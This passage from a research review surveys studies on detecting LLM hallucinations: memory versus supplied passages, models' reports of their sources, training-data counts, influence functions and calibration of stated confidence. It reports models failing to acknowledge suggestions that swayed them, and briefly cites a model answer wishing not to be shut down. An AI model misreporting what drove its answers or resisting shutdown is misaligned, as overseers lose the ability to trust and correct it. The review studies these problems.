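Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 claims and could not for another 205. Given the altered passages, it answered from memory for 29 of the claims it knew (13.2%) and six of those it didn't (2.9%). Prior knowledge thus made an answer from memory more than four times as likely. But the model followed the altered passages for the other 191 claims it knew. Flagging every claim it knew would therefore catch 29 of the 35 answers from memory, but 87% of the flags would be wrong. The AUROC of the best method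 fell from 0.776 to 0.651 among the claims the model knew.

A working detector would also have to find the suspicious number by itself. When the tested detector had to examine every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers, its AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668, and it ranked the suspicious number first in only about half of the answers.

If a false alarm is as harmful as a miss, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are right. The highest precision on any model was 45%, so flagging did more harm than good. When a miss was counted as three times as harmful as a false alarm, flagging reduced the total harm by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, by 7% or less for two other models, and not at all for the remaining three.

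These harms come from false information about where a claim came from, not from false claims. Answers from memory were usually correct in this experiment, because a claim counted as coming from memory only if the model repeated the value from the unaltered passages. The answers that followed the altered passages were wrong. Someone who used the detector to look for errors would have flagged the correct answer "1977" for *Smokey and the Bandit* and missed the wrong date of 1967 for the iPhone.

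Answering from memory is most harmful when the documents are right and the model's knowledge is out of date. For example, if a hospital changes a recommended dose, a model might give the old dose and cite the new guideline. A reader could catch this mistake by comparing the dose in the answer with the one in the guideline. The altered passages imitate this situation.

### Asking the model which source it used

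A user can also ask the model what it relied on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested this on eleven leading models with questions that included a suggested answer from the user. Each model had to end its reply with a line naming the information it had relied on, or "none". The researchers then asked the same question four times without the suggestion. The suggestion counted as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer at most once in the four repeats. It counted as having no influence if the model had not adopted it, or if the model gave the suggested answer in at least three repeats.

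Nine of the models acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate. It acknowledged 55% of the influential suggestions and credited 23% of the others, for an average accuracy of 66% across the two kinds of case, compared with 50% for guessing.

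Training on the results of such removal tests raised this average from 49% to 86% for the small model Qwen3-8B. The improvement carried over only partly to kinds of information not in the training data. Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting other influences.

The definition of influence used here conflicts with that of Abbas and colleagues. For 191 claims, Qwen2.5-7B could give the original value without the passages but followed the passages when they were altered. A removal test would find that the passages had no influence on these claims, because the model could give the same answer without them, while the test that changes the value attributes the claims to the passages. For another six claims, the test that changes the value attributes the answer to memory, but a removal test would find that the passages had influence, because the model could not produce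 the value without them. The two tests would therefore disagree on 197 of 425 claims, or 46%. Neither test is wrong, because an answer can have two sources that are each sufficient. A published rate of answers from memory is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

Models' reports about their sources seem to depend on something that happened while they were answering. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four open models whether an answer had come from the document or from their own knowledge. Before asking, they altered the intermediate results that a model stores as it processes text. Replacing or deleting the stored results for the document never changed the report. When they replaced the results for the question and answer with those from a run in which the model had reported the other source, the report always reversed,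 even though the wording was identical.

The models were therefore not rereading the document to work out where the answer came from. But the researchers kept only the runs in which the model originally reported the expected source, so the experiment doesn't show how often such reports are right. Afendulev and colleagues also could not tell whether the stored results record that the model used the document or only that a relevant document was available. When a document stated that Paris is the capital of France, the models reported the document as their source, though they gave the same answer without it.

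## Studies that look for an answer's support in the training text

When a model answers from memory, there are no supplied documents to check, but its training text may contain support for the answer. The model should also be more likely to invent an answer when that text contains little about the subject, as the theorem about facts seen once would predict. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports results consistent with this. OLMo-2-7B, whose training text is public, answered 1,000 questions without documents. It got about 12% right when the names in a question occurred in its training text 50 times or fewer on average, and 25% when they occurred more often.

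Rarity is therefore a weak warning sign, because the model also got most questions about common names wrong. Using only this cutoff of 50 to separate right answers from wrong ones would give an AUROC of about 0.60.

Reading trillions of words for every question would take too long, so researchers build an index called a suffix array. It lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. In the suffix array for "The capital of Germany is Berlin and the capital of France is Paris", the positions where "capital of France" and "capital of Germany" start are next to each other. All occurrences of "capital of" form a single block, and the length of the block is the number of times the phrase appears. A program can find where a block starts by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4 trillion tokens. An index of that size needs about 28 terabytes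 of disk space.

### Phrase counts as a warning sign

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether phrase counts from a model's training text can detect hallucinations. They used two RedPajama models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and indexed nearly all of the models' 1.3 trillion tokens of training text. Two of the three question sets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, test general knowledge without documents. In the third, CoQA, the answer is usually a short phrase from a supplied passage. They counted how often the training text contained sequences of one to five tokens from each question, shorter sequences from the answer, and key phrases such as "Communist Manifesto".

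For the larger model, counts from the question had an AUROC of about 0.6 on the general-knowledge sets and were useless on CoQA. Counts from the answer were hard to interpret because very common answers were often wrong. On CoQA, however, a frequent answer was a strong sign of a correct one, at least when marking required an exact match. Token probability was the best single measure on all three sets.

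Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so random guessing would score 50%. The simplest classifier sets one threshold for token probability, while a decision tree applies several thresholds in turn.

| Classifier | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold, token probability | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Decision tree, token probability | 77.3% | 58.8% |
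| Decision tree, phrase counts added | 78.1% | 72.7% |
| Neural network, token probability | 77.6% | 54.6% |
| Neural network, phrase counts added | 78.1% | 58.8% |

On TriviaQA, the counts added less than a point of accuracy, which is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On NQ-Open, the decision tree with counts was 14 points more accurate than the tree without them, but 8.5 points more accurate than the single threshold, which is the fairer comparison because the threshold did better than the tree without counts. The neural network with counts did worse than the threshold. The NQ-Open results also varied widely, with standard deviations of 6 to 13 points across five runs.

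The counts may not account for all of the gain, because the classifiers that used them also used the probability that the model assigned to the question. Some of the hallucinations were also easy to spot. A decision tree that used a related score picked out 57 wrong outputs, including some where the model had written only "Q:" instead of an answer. A one-line filter could catch the "Q:" outputs without an index of the training text.

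### Retrieving documents when counts are low

QuCo-RAG uses counts from the training text to decide when a model should look something up. One test question asks for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. Without retrieved documents, the model named the wrong director, Igor Maslennikov. QuCo-RAG handles the question in two stages.

1. It counts how often the names in the question occur in the training text, and retrieves documents if the average is below 1,000. The film's title is rare, so the program retrieved documents, and the model then correctly named Xawery Żuławski as the director.
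2. It breaks each sentence of the answer into claims that link two entities, such as people, places or dates, and counts the passages of about 1,000 tokens that contain both. The model had named Żuławski's mother as "Anna Żuławski", but the two names never occurred together. The program searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother", and the model corrected the name to Małgorzata Braunek.

Min and colleagues compared this with methods that retrieve documents when the model's internal calculations show uncertainty. One of them, DRAGIN, measured little uncertainty about Maslennikov. On another film question, it measured low uncertainty for a wrong director, Mario Camerini, but high uncertainty for "II", which came from the question.

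The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the expected answer on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

| Model | 2WikiMultihopQA, best other method | 2WikiMultihopQA, QuCo-RAG | HotpotQA, best other method | HotpotQA, QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 25.3% | 32.7% | 29.7% | 35.3% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 29.7% | 41.7% | 29.7% | 35.0% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 37.4% | 46.8% | 30.8% | 41.6% |

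The gains range from 5.3 to 12 points. Min and colleagues also tried the method on Llama-3, Qwen2.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-chat, whose developers have not disclosed their training text, using OLMo-2's training text as a substitute. QuCo-RAG again did best, by 2.7 to 14.1 points. GPT-5-chat's accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA was 59.7% with QuCo-RAG, compared with 51.0% with the next-best method.

The researchers attribute this to the large overlap between the web texts that different developers use. But the counts might help even if the overlap were small, because two names that never appear together in trillions of words are probably unconnected, whatever text the model was trained on. The counts would then work as a rough fact check rather than a measure of the model's knowledge.

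Final answers also depend on what the program retrieves, so better answers do not directly measure how well the counts detect invented claims. QuCo-RAG leaves the suspect name out of its search, while DRAGIN searched for "Igor Maslennikov mother" and got no useful documents. QuCo-RAG also retrieved documents about twice as often as DRAGIN on 2WikiMultihopQA with the 7B model. But frequent retrieval can't be the whole explanation, because a method that retrieved documents after every sentence got only 21.1% right.

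To test detection on a small scale, Min and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark the invented sentences in 200 wrong answers from each question set. The co-occurrence check had flagged 190 of the 385 marked sentences, or 49%. In 123 of the 195 it missed, the two entities occur together in the training text, but not in the relation the model gave. For example, a page about a film usually names its lead actor, so the check would accept a claim that the actor directed it. Also searching for the wording of the whole claim raised detection to 79% but increased the number of retrievals by 39% to 51%.

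The test included only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often the check flags correct ones, and the precision of the flags is unknown. A false alarm does little harm in QuCo-RAG, where a flag only triggers another search, but it matters more if a reader takes the flag as a sign of error.

### Tracing an answer to particular documents

Unlike a count, OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the documents in which a phrase occurs (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). It compares an answer with the full training text of the model that wrote it, which for the largest model covered in the paper is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds the longest word-for-word matches within sentences and keeps those made up of the rarest words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25, a standard keyword-search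 score. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length.

In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found the same words in the model's training text, and the user could open the original web page to judge whether it was reliable. Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that the statement is true, or proof that the document caused the model to write it. They measured how relevant the documents were to the answer but did not test whether false answers had fewer matches than true ones.

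*Influence functions* are meant to get closer to the cause. They estimate how a model's output would change if a particular document were missing from its training text, without the cost of training the model again. For a training document z and an answer q, the estimate is

influence(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) and g(q) are gradients, which measure how small changes to each model parameter would affect the model's predictions of z and q. H, the Hessian, describes how those effects change as the parameters move. If the result is large and positive, learning z made the model more likely to produce q. H is too big to calculate exactly for a language model, so every practical method approximates it.

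Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports estimates of how much training texts influenced the answers of models with up to 52 billion parameters. When the answer expressed a wish not to be shut down, the most influential texts for a small model shared phrases with it, such as "continue existing", while those for the largest model shared themes, such as survival. A small fraction of the training text had most of the influence, but no single passage had much, so an answer may not have a single source.

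The methods are also poor at finding the sentences that state a fact. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that could have taught certain facts. They found 261 facts that only the model with the full text had learned. An accurate method should trace such a fact to sentences that name both of its entities, such as Paris and France. Among the ten sentences that one standard method ranked as most influential for each fact, only 19% named both entities, while 66% named just one. The best method reached 26% on the Wikipedia model.

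*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied an influence-tracing method called TrackStar to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training text. Sindlinger and colleagues note that BM25, a keyword search method, found more of the passages that stated the relevant fact than TrackStar did. *DATE-LM* (2025) argues that earlier tests of this kind favour keyword search because the passages they treat as correct tend to share words with the question.

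In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) designed a test that makes shared words less useful for finding an answer's source. They had models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that do not exist, then trained nine language models on these articles and on reworded versions of them. They also wrote decoys that kept an article's subject and style but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the questions. Their ranking program placed a correct source among its top ten documents for 52.2% of answers, compared with 37.3% for the best text search. The program's rate was 77.2% for plain questions but only 17.7% for indirect ones.

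Every question in this test had a source, so the test can't show whether the program would recognise an answer without one. The program always returns a ranked list, even for an invented answer. Li and colleagues leave adding a calibrated confidence score to future work. Such a score could show when even the top document is a poor match.

Tracing can still help a developer who already knows about an error. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, planted errors in the training data of a program that summarises news, for instance by replacing "England" with "China" in some summaries. They looked for training examples that made the program's wrong output more likely than a corrected version, and found the planted errors almost perfectly. On real news data, removing the examples the method identified and retraining cut the number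 of invented names by 70%. But the method requires some known errors and their corrections. None of these tracing studies tested whether low influence or a poor match can reveal an invention that nobody has identified yet.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, instead traced self-reported confidence to training texts. For each question, they found ten texts that resembled the question and answer and ten that resembled the request for a confidence score, then compared the two kinds in pairs to see which text had more influence on the score. The text about confidence had more influence in about 56% of comparisons for OLMo2-13B, compared with 41% for the smaller OLMo2-7B. This suggests that the larger model's confidence partly imitates how people express certainty, although influence estimates for single documents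 are noisy.

### Where searching the training text fails

Methods that rely on exact wording can miss support that is phrased differently. Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of the five-token sequences in NQ-Open questions never occur in RedPajama's training text, although many are ordinary phrases such as "asked king to send him". QuCo-RAG can raise a false alarm if an answer has "NYC" where the relevant documents have "New York City". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured the problem in computer code by renaming variables and other identifiers. OLMoTrace did better than another method on snippets of seven tokens but much worse on those longer than 15, because each new name breaks a match.

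A model can also combine facts from separate documents to reach a correct answer that no training document states, such as George Harrison's age when *Wonderwall Music* came out. In the experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, a model trained on the full text got about 660 of the tested facts right. For a second model, the researchers removed every sentence they could find that named both entities in a fact, and many that named only one. This model still got about 400 of the 660 right. It may have worked some out from related facts, learned some from sentences that the filter missed, or picked common answers, since the test was multiple choice.

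Common falsehoods cause the opposite error, because the training text appears to support them. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) searched training collections for the hallucinations of several models. When models wrote code that relied on software packages that do not exist, the names of those packages often appeared in the training text exactly as the models gave them. A phrase count would have missed these errors, but a search of the official package index caught them. The study also found that when models gave the wrong colleges for US senators, the training text often contained the right ones, so good coverage of a subject doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

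Finally, most users of commercial models cannot search the training text, because the developers do not publish it. Searching a public text collection instead can show that a phrase is common on the web, but not that a particular model learned from a particular page. Any fixed collection also goes out of date. An index built in 2024 contains no 2025 sports results, so a correct result that a model learned from newer training text would look made up.

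## Experiments that compare self-reported confidence with accuracy

Users of commercial chatbots can rarely see a model's training text or token probabilities, but they can always ask the model how sure it is. Researchers have tested whether the stated confidence matches how often the answers are correct (calibration) and whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones (ranking).

### Ways of asking for confidence

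Most experiments ask models to give their confidence as a number along with the answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models choose one of four options and give a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt explained that 100 meant complete certainty and 25 a random guess. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) instead asked for a probability for every option. It rescaled probabilities that didn't add up to 1, so a model that gave 0.9 to one option and 0.3 to another ended up with a confidence of 0.75 in the first.

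In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) used a second request to ask small open models how confident they were in each answer. One version of the request asked for a decimal between 0 and 1, and another asked for a percentage.

A model can also express doubt in words, such as "it is probably C", but researchers must then convert those words into a number. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) collected hedged answers in seven languages and asked up to ten people per language for the lowest and highest confidence that each answer conveyed. A program then estimated values for new hedges from the most similar ones in the collection. The scores depend on these readers as well as on the models, because words like "probably" have no correct numerical value to check against.

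The format of a confidence measure greatly affects its calibration. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and found that token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers, then worded hedges, and finally self-reported percentages. Some of these percentages were below 25%, which is inconsistent because the option a model prefers out of four should get at least 25%. When the researchers removed the options and let a few of the models answer freely, hedges did better than token probabilities, but both were very poorly calibrated, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.490 for hedges and 0.537 for token probabilities.

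A change of format can also improve ranking while making calibration worse. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, asking Claude Sonnet 5 about its answer in a second request raised the AUROC from 0.937 to 0.959 but raised the ECE from 0.048 to 0.075. Rewording the second request raised DeepSeek Flash's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, but two rewordings lowered Sonnet's to 0.927 and 0.909. Each model made only eight or nine errors, so these differences in ranking could easily be due to chance and are no reason to prefer one wording.

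Some replies contain no usable number. Karmakar and Chatterjee's program could read a confidence in only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies to one of five prompts on a sentiment test, although other prompts usually worked. Michael and colleagues left out unreadable answers, including 54 in which a model wrote something like "maybe". ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead counted refusals as random guesses with 25% confidence, because leaving them out would make models that refuse hard questions look better than they are.

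### Why the early studies seem to disagree

Three early papers appear to disagree about whether models know when they are right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that models could evaluate their own answers and learn to predict which questions they could answer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that stated confidence was often better calibrated than token probability in models trained on human feedback. But *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found widespread overconfidence, and no method of asking for confidence that worked best everywhere.

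These findings are compatible because the papers measured different things. Kadavath and colleagues mainly measured P(True), which is the token probability of the word "True", not a number that the model wrote. Tian and colleagues compared two signals with each other, while Xiong and colleagues compared stated confidence with accuracy. If a model is right 75% of the time, states 90% confidence and has an average token probability of 98%, its stated confidence is better calibrated than its token probability but still 15 points too high.

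The models and questions also differed. Grimbly (2026) points out in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* that Tian and colleagues' result came from closed models answering short questions in English and was mixed for the one open model, Llama-2-70B-Chat. Grimbly's own multiple-choice tests of open models showed no advantage for stated confidence.

Comparing token probabilities with stated confidence is even harder when a model reasons before answering. Once it has written "the answer should be C", it gives the letter C a very high probability, even if its reasoning was doubtful. Michael and colleagues had planned to make this comparison, but decided that this effect undermined the test. For the three models they could check, stated confidence was only slightly better calibrated than token probabilities.

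### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on difficult logic problems from a law school admission test, but all except the small model Llama-3.1-8B were underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension.

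The sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers designed LifeEval, a test that can vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. The test gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death, then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Guessing within one year is hard, but guessing within 20 is easy, especially when the person is already 80.

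No real person is involved. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the probability that each guess is right. Let Sᵢ be the probability that someone of the given sex and age survives to age i, and qᵢ the probability that a person who reaches age i dies at that age. A guess of k years with a margin of r is then right with probability

sum of Sᵢ × qᵢ for every age i from k − r to k + r

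Suppose that 3.2% of the people in question die at 79, 3.4% at 80 and 3.5% at 81. A guess of 80 with a one-year margin has a 10.1% chance of being right, so a well-calibrated model should state about 10%. The averages for the hardest and easiest margins were far from this ideal:

| Margin | Stated confidence | Probability of being right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
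| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

Averaging across difficulty hides both errors. If a test contained equal numbers of questions with one-year and 20-year margins, average confidence would be 57.4% and average accuracy 50.8%, a gap of 6.6 points. If 32% of the questions had the one-year margin and 68% the 20-year margin, the gap would disappear, although the models' confidence would be just as far from their accuracy on each kind. For the same reason, the overall gap between 88% and 79% depends on the mix of questions as well as on the models. The ECE can also hide these errors because it groups answers by confidence, not by difficulty.

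Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They scored about the same as the six chat models on LifeEval, but their confidence matched their accuracy much more closely.

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (best possible: 56.8%) | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 points | 0.73 points |
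| Correlation of confidence with the true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

In the fourth row, a higher figure means that confidence fell less as the questions got harder. The figure was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence barely changed with difficulty, and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. The correlations suggest that the reasoning models also ranked their answers better. But reasoning may not be the cause, since these models differ from the chat models in other ways.

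People show the same pattern, and part of the explanation is statistical. If confidence is only weakly correlated with accuracy, it tends to be too high where accuracy is low and too low where accuracy is high.

LifeEval avoids the usual marking errors because it scores a guess by its probability of being right. Its life tables assume that death rates stay as they were in a single year, so they only approximate how long real people live, and the models may have seen them in training. The results on the other sets need more caution. Only 86 of the 230 logic problems remained after the researchers dropped those that any model had failed to answer in a usable form, and the dropped problems may have been harder. In HaluEval, the models judged supplied answers, about half of which were deliberately false, so overconfidence there means that a model accepted false answers it was given, not that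 it overrated its own.

### Small models on a hard benchmark

The largest gaps between stated confidence and accuracy come from small models on questions they mostly get wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions with up to ten options. Average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy.

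| Model | Accuracy | ECE of token probability | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

These figures imply an average stated confidence of roughly 85% to 98%. Llama-3.2-3B stands out because its token probabilities were fairly well calibrated while its self-reported confidence was far too high. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal changed the size of the gap for some models but not its direction.

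On four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability and sometimes worse, so the gap of 60 to 78 points may not apply beyond the benchmark where it was measured. These models do little better than guessing on that benchmark, and most of the prompts did not let them reason before answering. The gap also does not measure how well their confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones.

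Karmakar and Chatterjee also found a fault in their scoring program, which looked for the answer only at the start of the reply or of its last line. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the models' average accuracies ranged from 70.5% to 89.7% with ordinary prompts but from 9.8% to 19.8% when the prompt asked for reasoning first. Changing the program recovered most of the lost accuracy.

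Answer keys can contain errors too. The one that Meyer and colleagues used listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, so the grading program marked the correct answer, eight, as wrong. They checked by hand only the answers that the program had marked wrong, so the check could raise the measured accuracy but not lower it.

### English and other languages

Confidence that is reliable in English may be unreliable in another language. Terranova and colleagues compared English with French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. Averaged across all their methods of measuring it, confidence was significantly better calibrated in English than in any of the other languages except French. Differences in accuracy did not fully explain the gap.

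Those languages are all widely used online, but Grimbly studied 16 African languages, most of which have far less text for a model to learn from. The main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 multiple-choice questions per language, which professionals translated from an English benchmark. Seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered about half as many questions correctly in the African languages as in English.

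The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.71 in English and 0.54 in the African languages, where it was barely better than guessing. Token probability had a higher AUROC in both, at 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The two measures were about equally calibrated in English, but in the African languages the expected calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability.

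The gap in ranking could mean that a model's confidence is less informative in an African language, or that the questions are simply harder for it there. Grimbly tried several ways of separating these explanations. Discarding correct English answers at random until the accuracies matched did not change the gap for token probability, so having fewer correct answers does not produce the gap by itself. Keeping only the hardest English questions cut the gap for stated confidence from 0.173 to 0.033, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The gap shrank because the models ranked their answers to hard English questions poorly too.

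Comparing questions of equal English difficulty brought back most or all of the gap. But a question that is easy in English may be hard in Yoruba or Zulu, and the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of English difficulty. The experiment therefore can't show which explanation is right, but it shows that a study could report a large gap or almost none, depending on which English questions it used.

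The expected calibration error (ECE) of token probability was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English on the full set, but 0.09 lower than on the hardest English questions, many of which the models got wrong with high confidence.

To measure the practical effect, Grimbly asked what share of questions in an African language a model could answer, starting with its most confident answers, before its error rate exceeded its English error rate. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, got 82% of the English questions right and 39% of the African ones. With a perfect ranking, it would give all its correct answers first and could then add wrong ones until they made up 18% of the answers given, which would let it answer 39/0.82, or about 48%, of the questions. Ranking by token probability let the seven models answer an average of 7.6% of the questions, compared with 50.8% for a perfect ranking.

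Recalibration reduced calibration error but did not improve the ranking of answers. Adjusting the token probabilities separately for each model and language lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) for African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05. The share of questions the models could answer stayed at 7.5% because the adjustment did not change the order of the answers. Recalibrating stated confidence reduced its ECE to 0.04, but its ranking of the answers stayed near chance.

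The answer keys come from the English benchmark, so a translation error could cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. This risk is higher for the Ewe, Lingala and Wolof versions because the translators worked from French. Grimbly found that the gap in token probability remained after removing questions with known faults in the English original, but this does not check the translations.

### Frontier models

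The strongest commercial models do much better on some tests. ConfidenceBench contains 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on mathematics, spatial reasoning, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that a model has almost no way to determine, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ranked 15 models by Brier score, where lower is better. Guessing at random with 25% confidence gives 0.1875, and five of the models scored worse.

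The Brier score depends on calibration, ranking and the accuracy of the answers. For comparison, the last column gives the score that a model would get if it stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. For a model that is right 76% of the time, this is 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.182.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
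| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

The top two models, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have the same Brier score, but Opus 4.6 gained more from varying its confidence and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more from its accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored at least as well by stating the same confidence for every answer. Flash-Lite, though from a newer generation than Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have scored much better by stating 55% every time.

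A model can rank its answers well by confidence on this test just by giving high confidence on arithmetic and 25% on questions about kiosks. The models often stated 25% for the "unknowable" questions but guessed right more often than that, so some of these questions probably contained clues. The human comparison is weak because it rests on one volunteer, whose scores in the four equally sized categories average 66%, not the reported 70.5%.

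The table gives average confidence and accuracy for two newer models, GPT-5.6-sol and Fable 5, as the work gets harder. Sánchez also tested them on reading charts, and on the invented financial documents with the relevant ones mixed in among others. The averages leave out a few Fable 5 answers that had no confidence score.

| Task | GPT-5.6-sol: confidence | GPT-5.6-sol: accuracy | Fable 5: confidence | Fable 5: accuracy |
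|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 97.9% | 97.1% | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Relevant documents mixed with others | 97.7% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 80.5% |

GPT-5.6-sol looks almost perfectly calibrated on charts, but its confidence stayed about the same when its accuracy fell by 18 points. Fable 5 was underconfident by about 8 points on charts and overconfident by about 8 on the hardest task, so an average over all three tasks would make it look well calibrated.

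Fable 5's confidence was more useful than GPT-5.6-sol's for finding errors. On the hardest task, 37 of Fable 5's answers had confidence below 90%, and these included 14 of its 23 errors. Only five of GPT-5.6-sol's answers had confidence below 90%. Four of those were wrong, but flagging only those five would miss 22 other errors.

The exact figures depend on Sánchez's automatic marking, which rejected some correct answers. Across six models on the hardest task, 72% of the answers marked wrong had confidence of 80% or more. A provisional re-marking by an automatic reviewer reduced this share to about half. Sánchez checked 34 answers that the reviewer had changed from wrong to right, and judged four of the changes unjustified.

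*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence on this task was only 0.1 points above its accuracy. Most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, while the leading models tested in July were close to calibrated. The July models' confidence also better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is weak evidence about hallucinations, because judging whether a portrait is AI-generated requires different knowledge from answering a factual question.

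A model's confidence can also help predict whether it will settle an open problem. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. They removed 13 after an audit and had it attempt the other 87. The AUROC for predicting which ones it would settle was 0.714, although leaving out conjectures that seemed hopeless probably made ranking harder. The model stated its probabilities before attempting the conjectures, so the experiment didn't test its confidence in finished answers. Open problems also have no answer key, so the result depends on how reliably the proofs were checked.

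Newer models may also be more consistent when they judge whether a text is faithful to its source. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that their verdicts and stated confidence agree more often than those of older models such as GPT-4.1. This does not test calibration, because a verdict and a confidence score can agree and both be wrong.

Developers' own tests show that models still sometimes sound more certain than they are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but also hallucinated slightly more. Anthropic found a similar trade-off in Mythos 5.1, which declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and so gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

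Models like these should not be assumed to have calibration errors as large as those of small open models. LifeEval offers the fairest comparison, because all 11 models scored between 48% and 55%, so differences in accuracy cannot explain much of the difference in calibration. The ECE was 0.142 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Model size alone does not explain this gap, since the larger Llama-3.1-70B had an ECE of 0.185. However, GPT-5.6-sol's results on charts and documents suggest that confidence changes too little with difficulty in these models too. A firm that relies on a model's confidence should therefore test the model on questions as hard as the firm's own, in the language its customers use.

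## Experiments on why self-reported confidence goes wrong and how training changes it

When a model states 95% confidence in a wrong answer, it may contain no information that the answer is doubtful, or it may contain that information but state a number that doesn't reflect it. Training can correct the second problem, but if the information is missing, asking for the model's confidence in a different way won't help.

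### Confidence that barely depends on the answer

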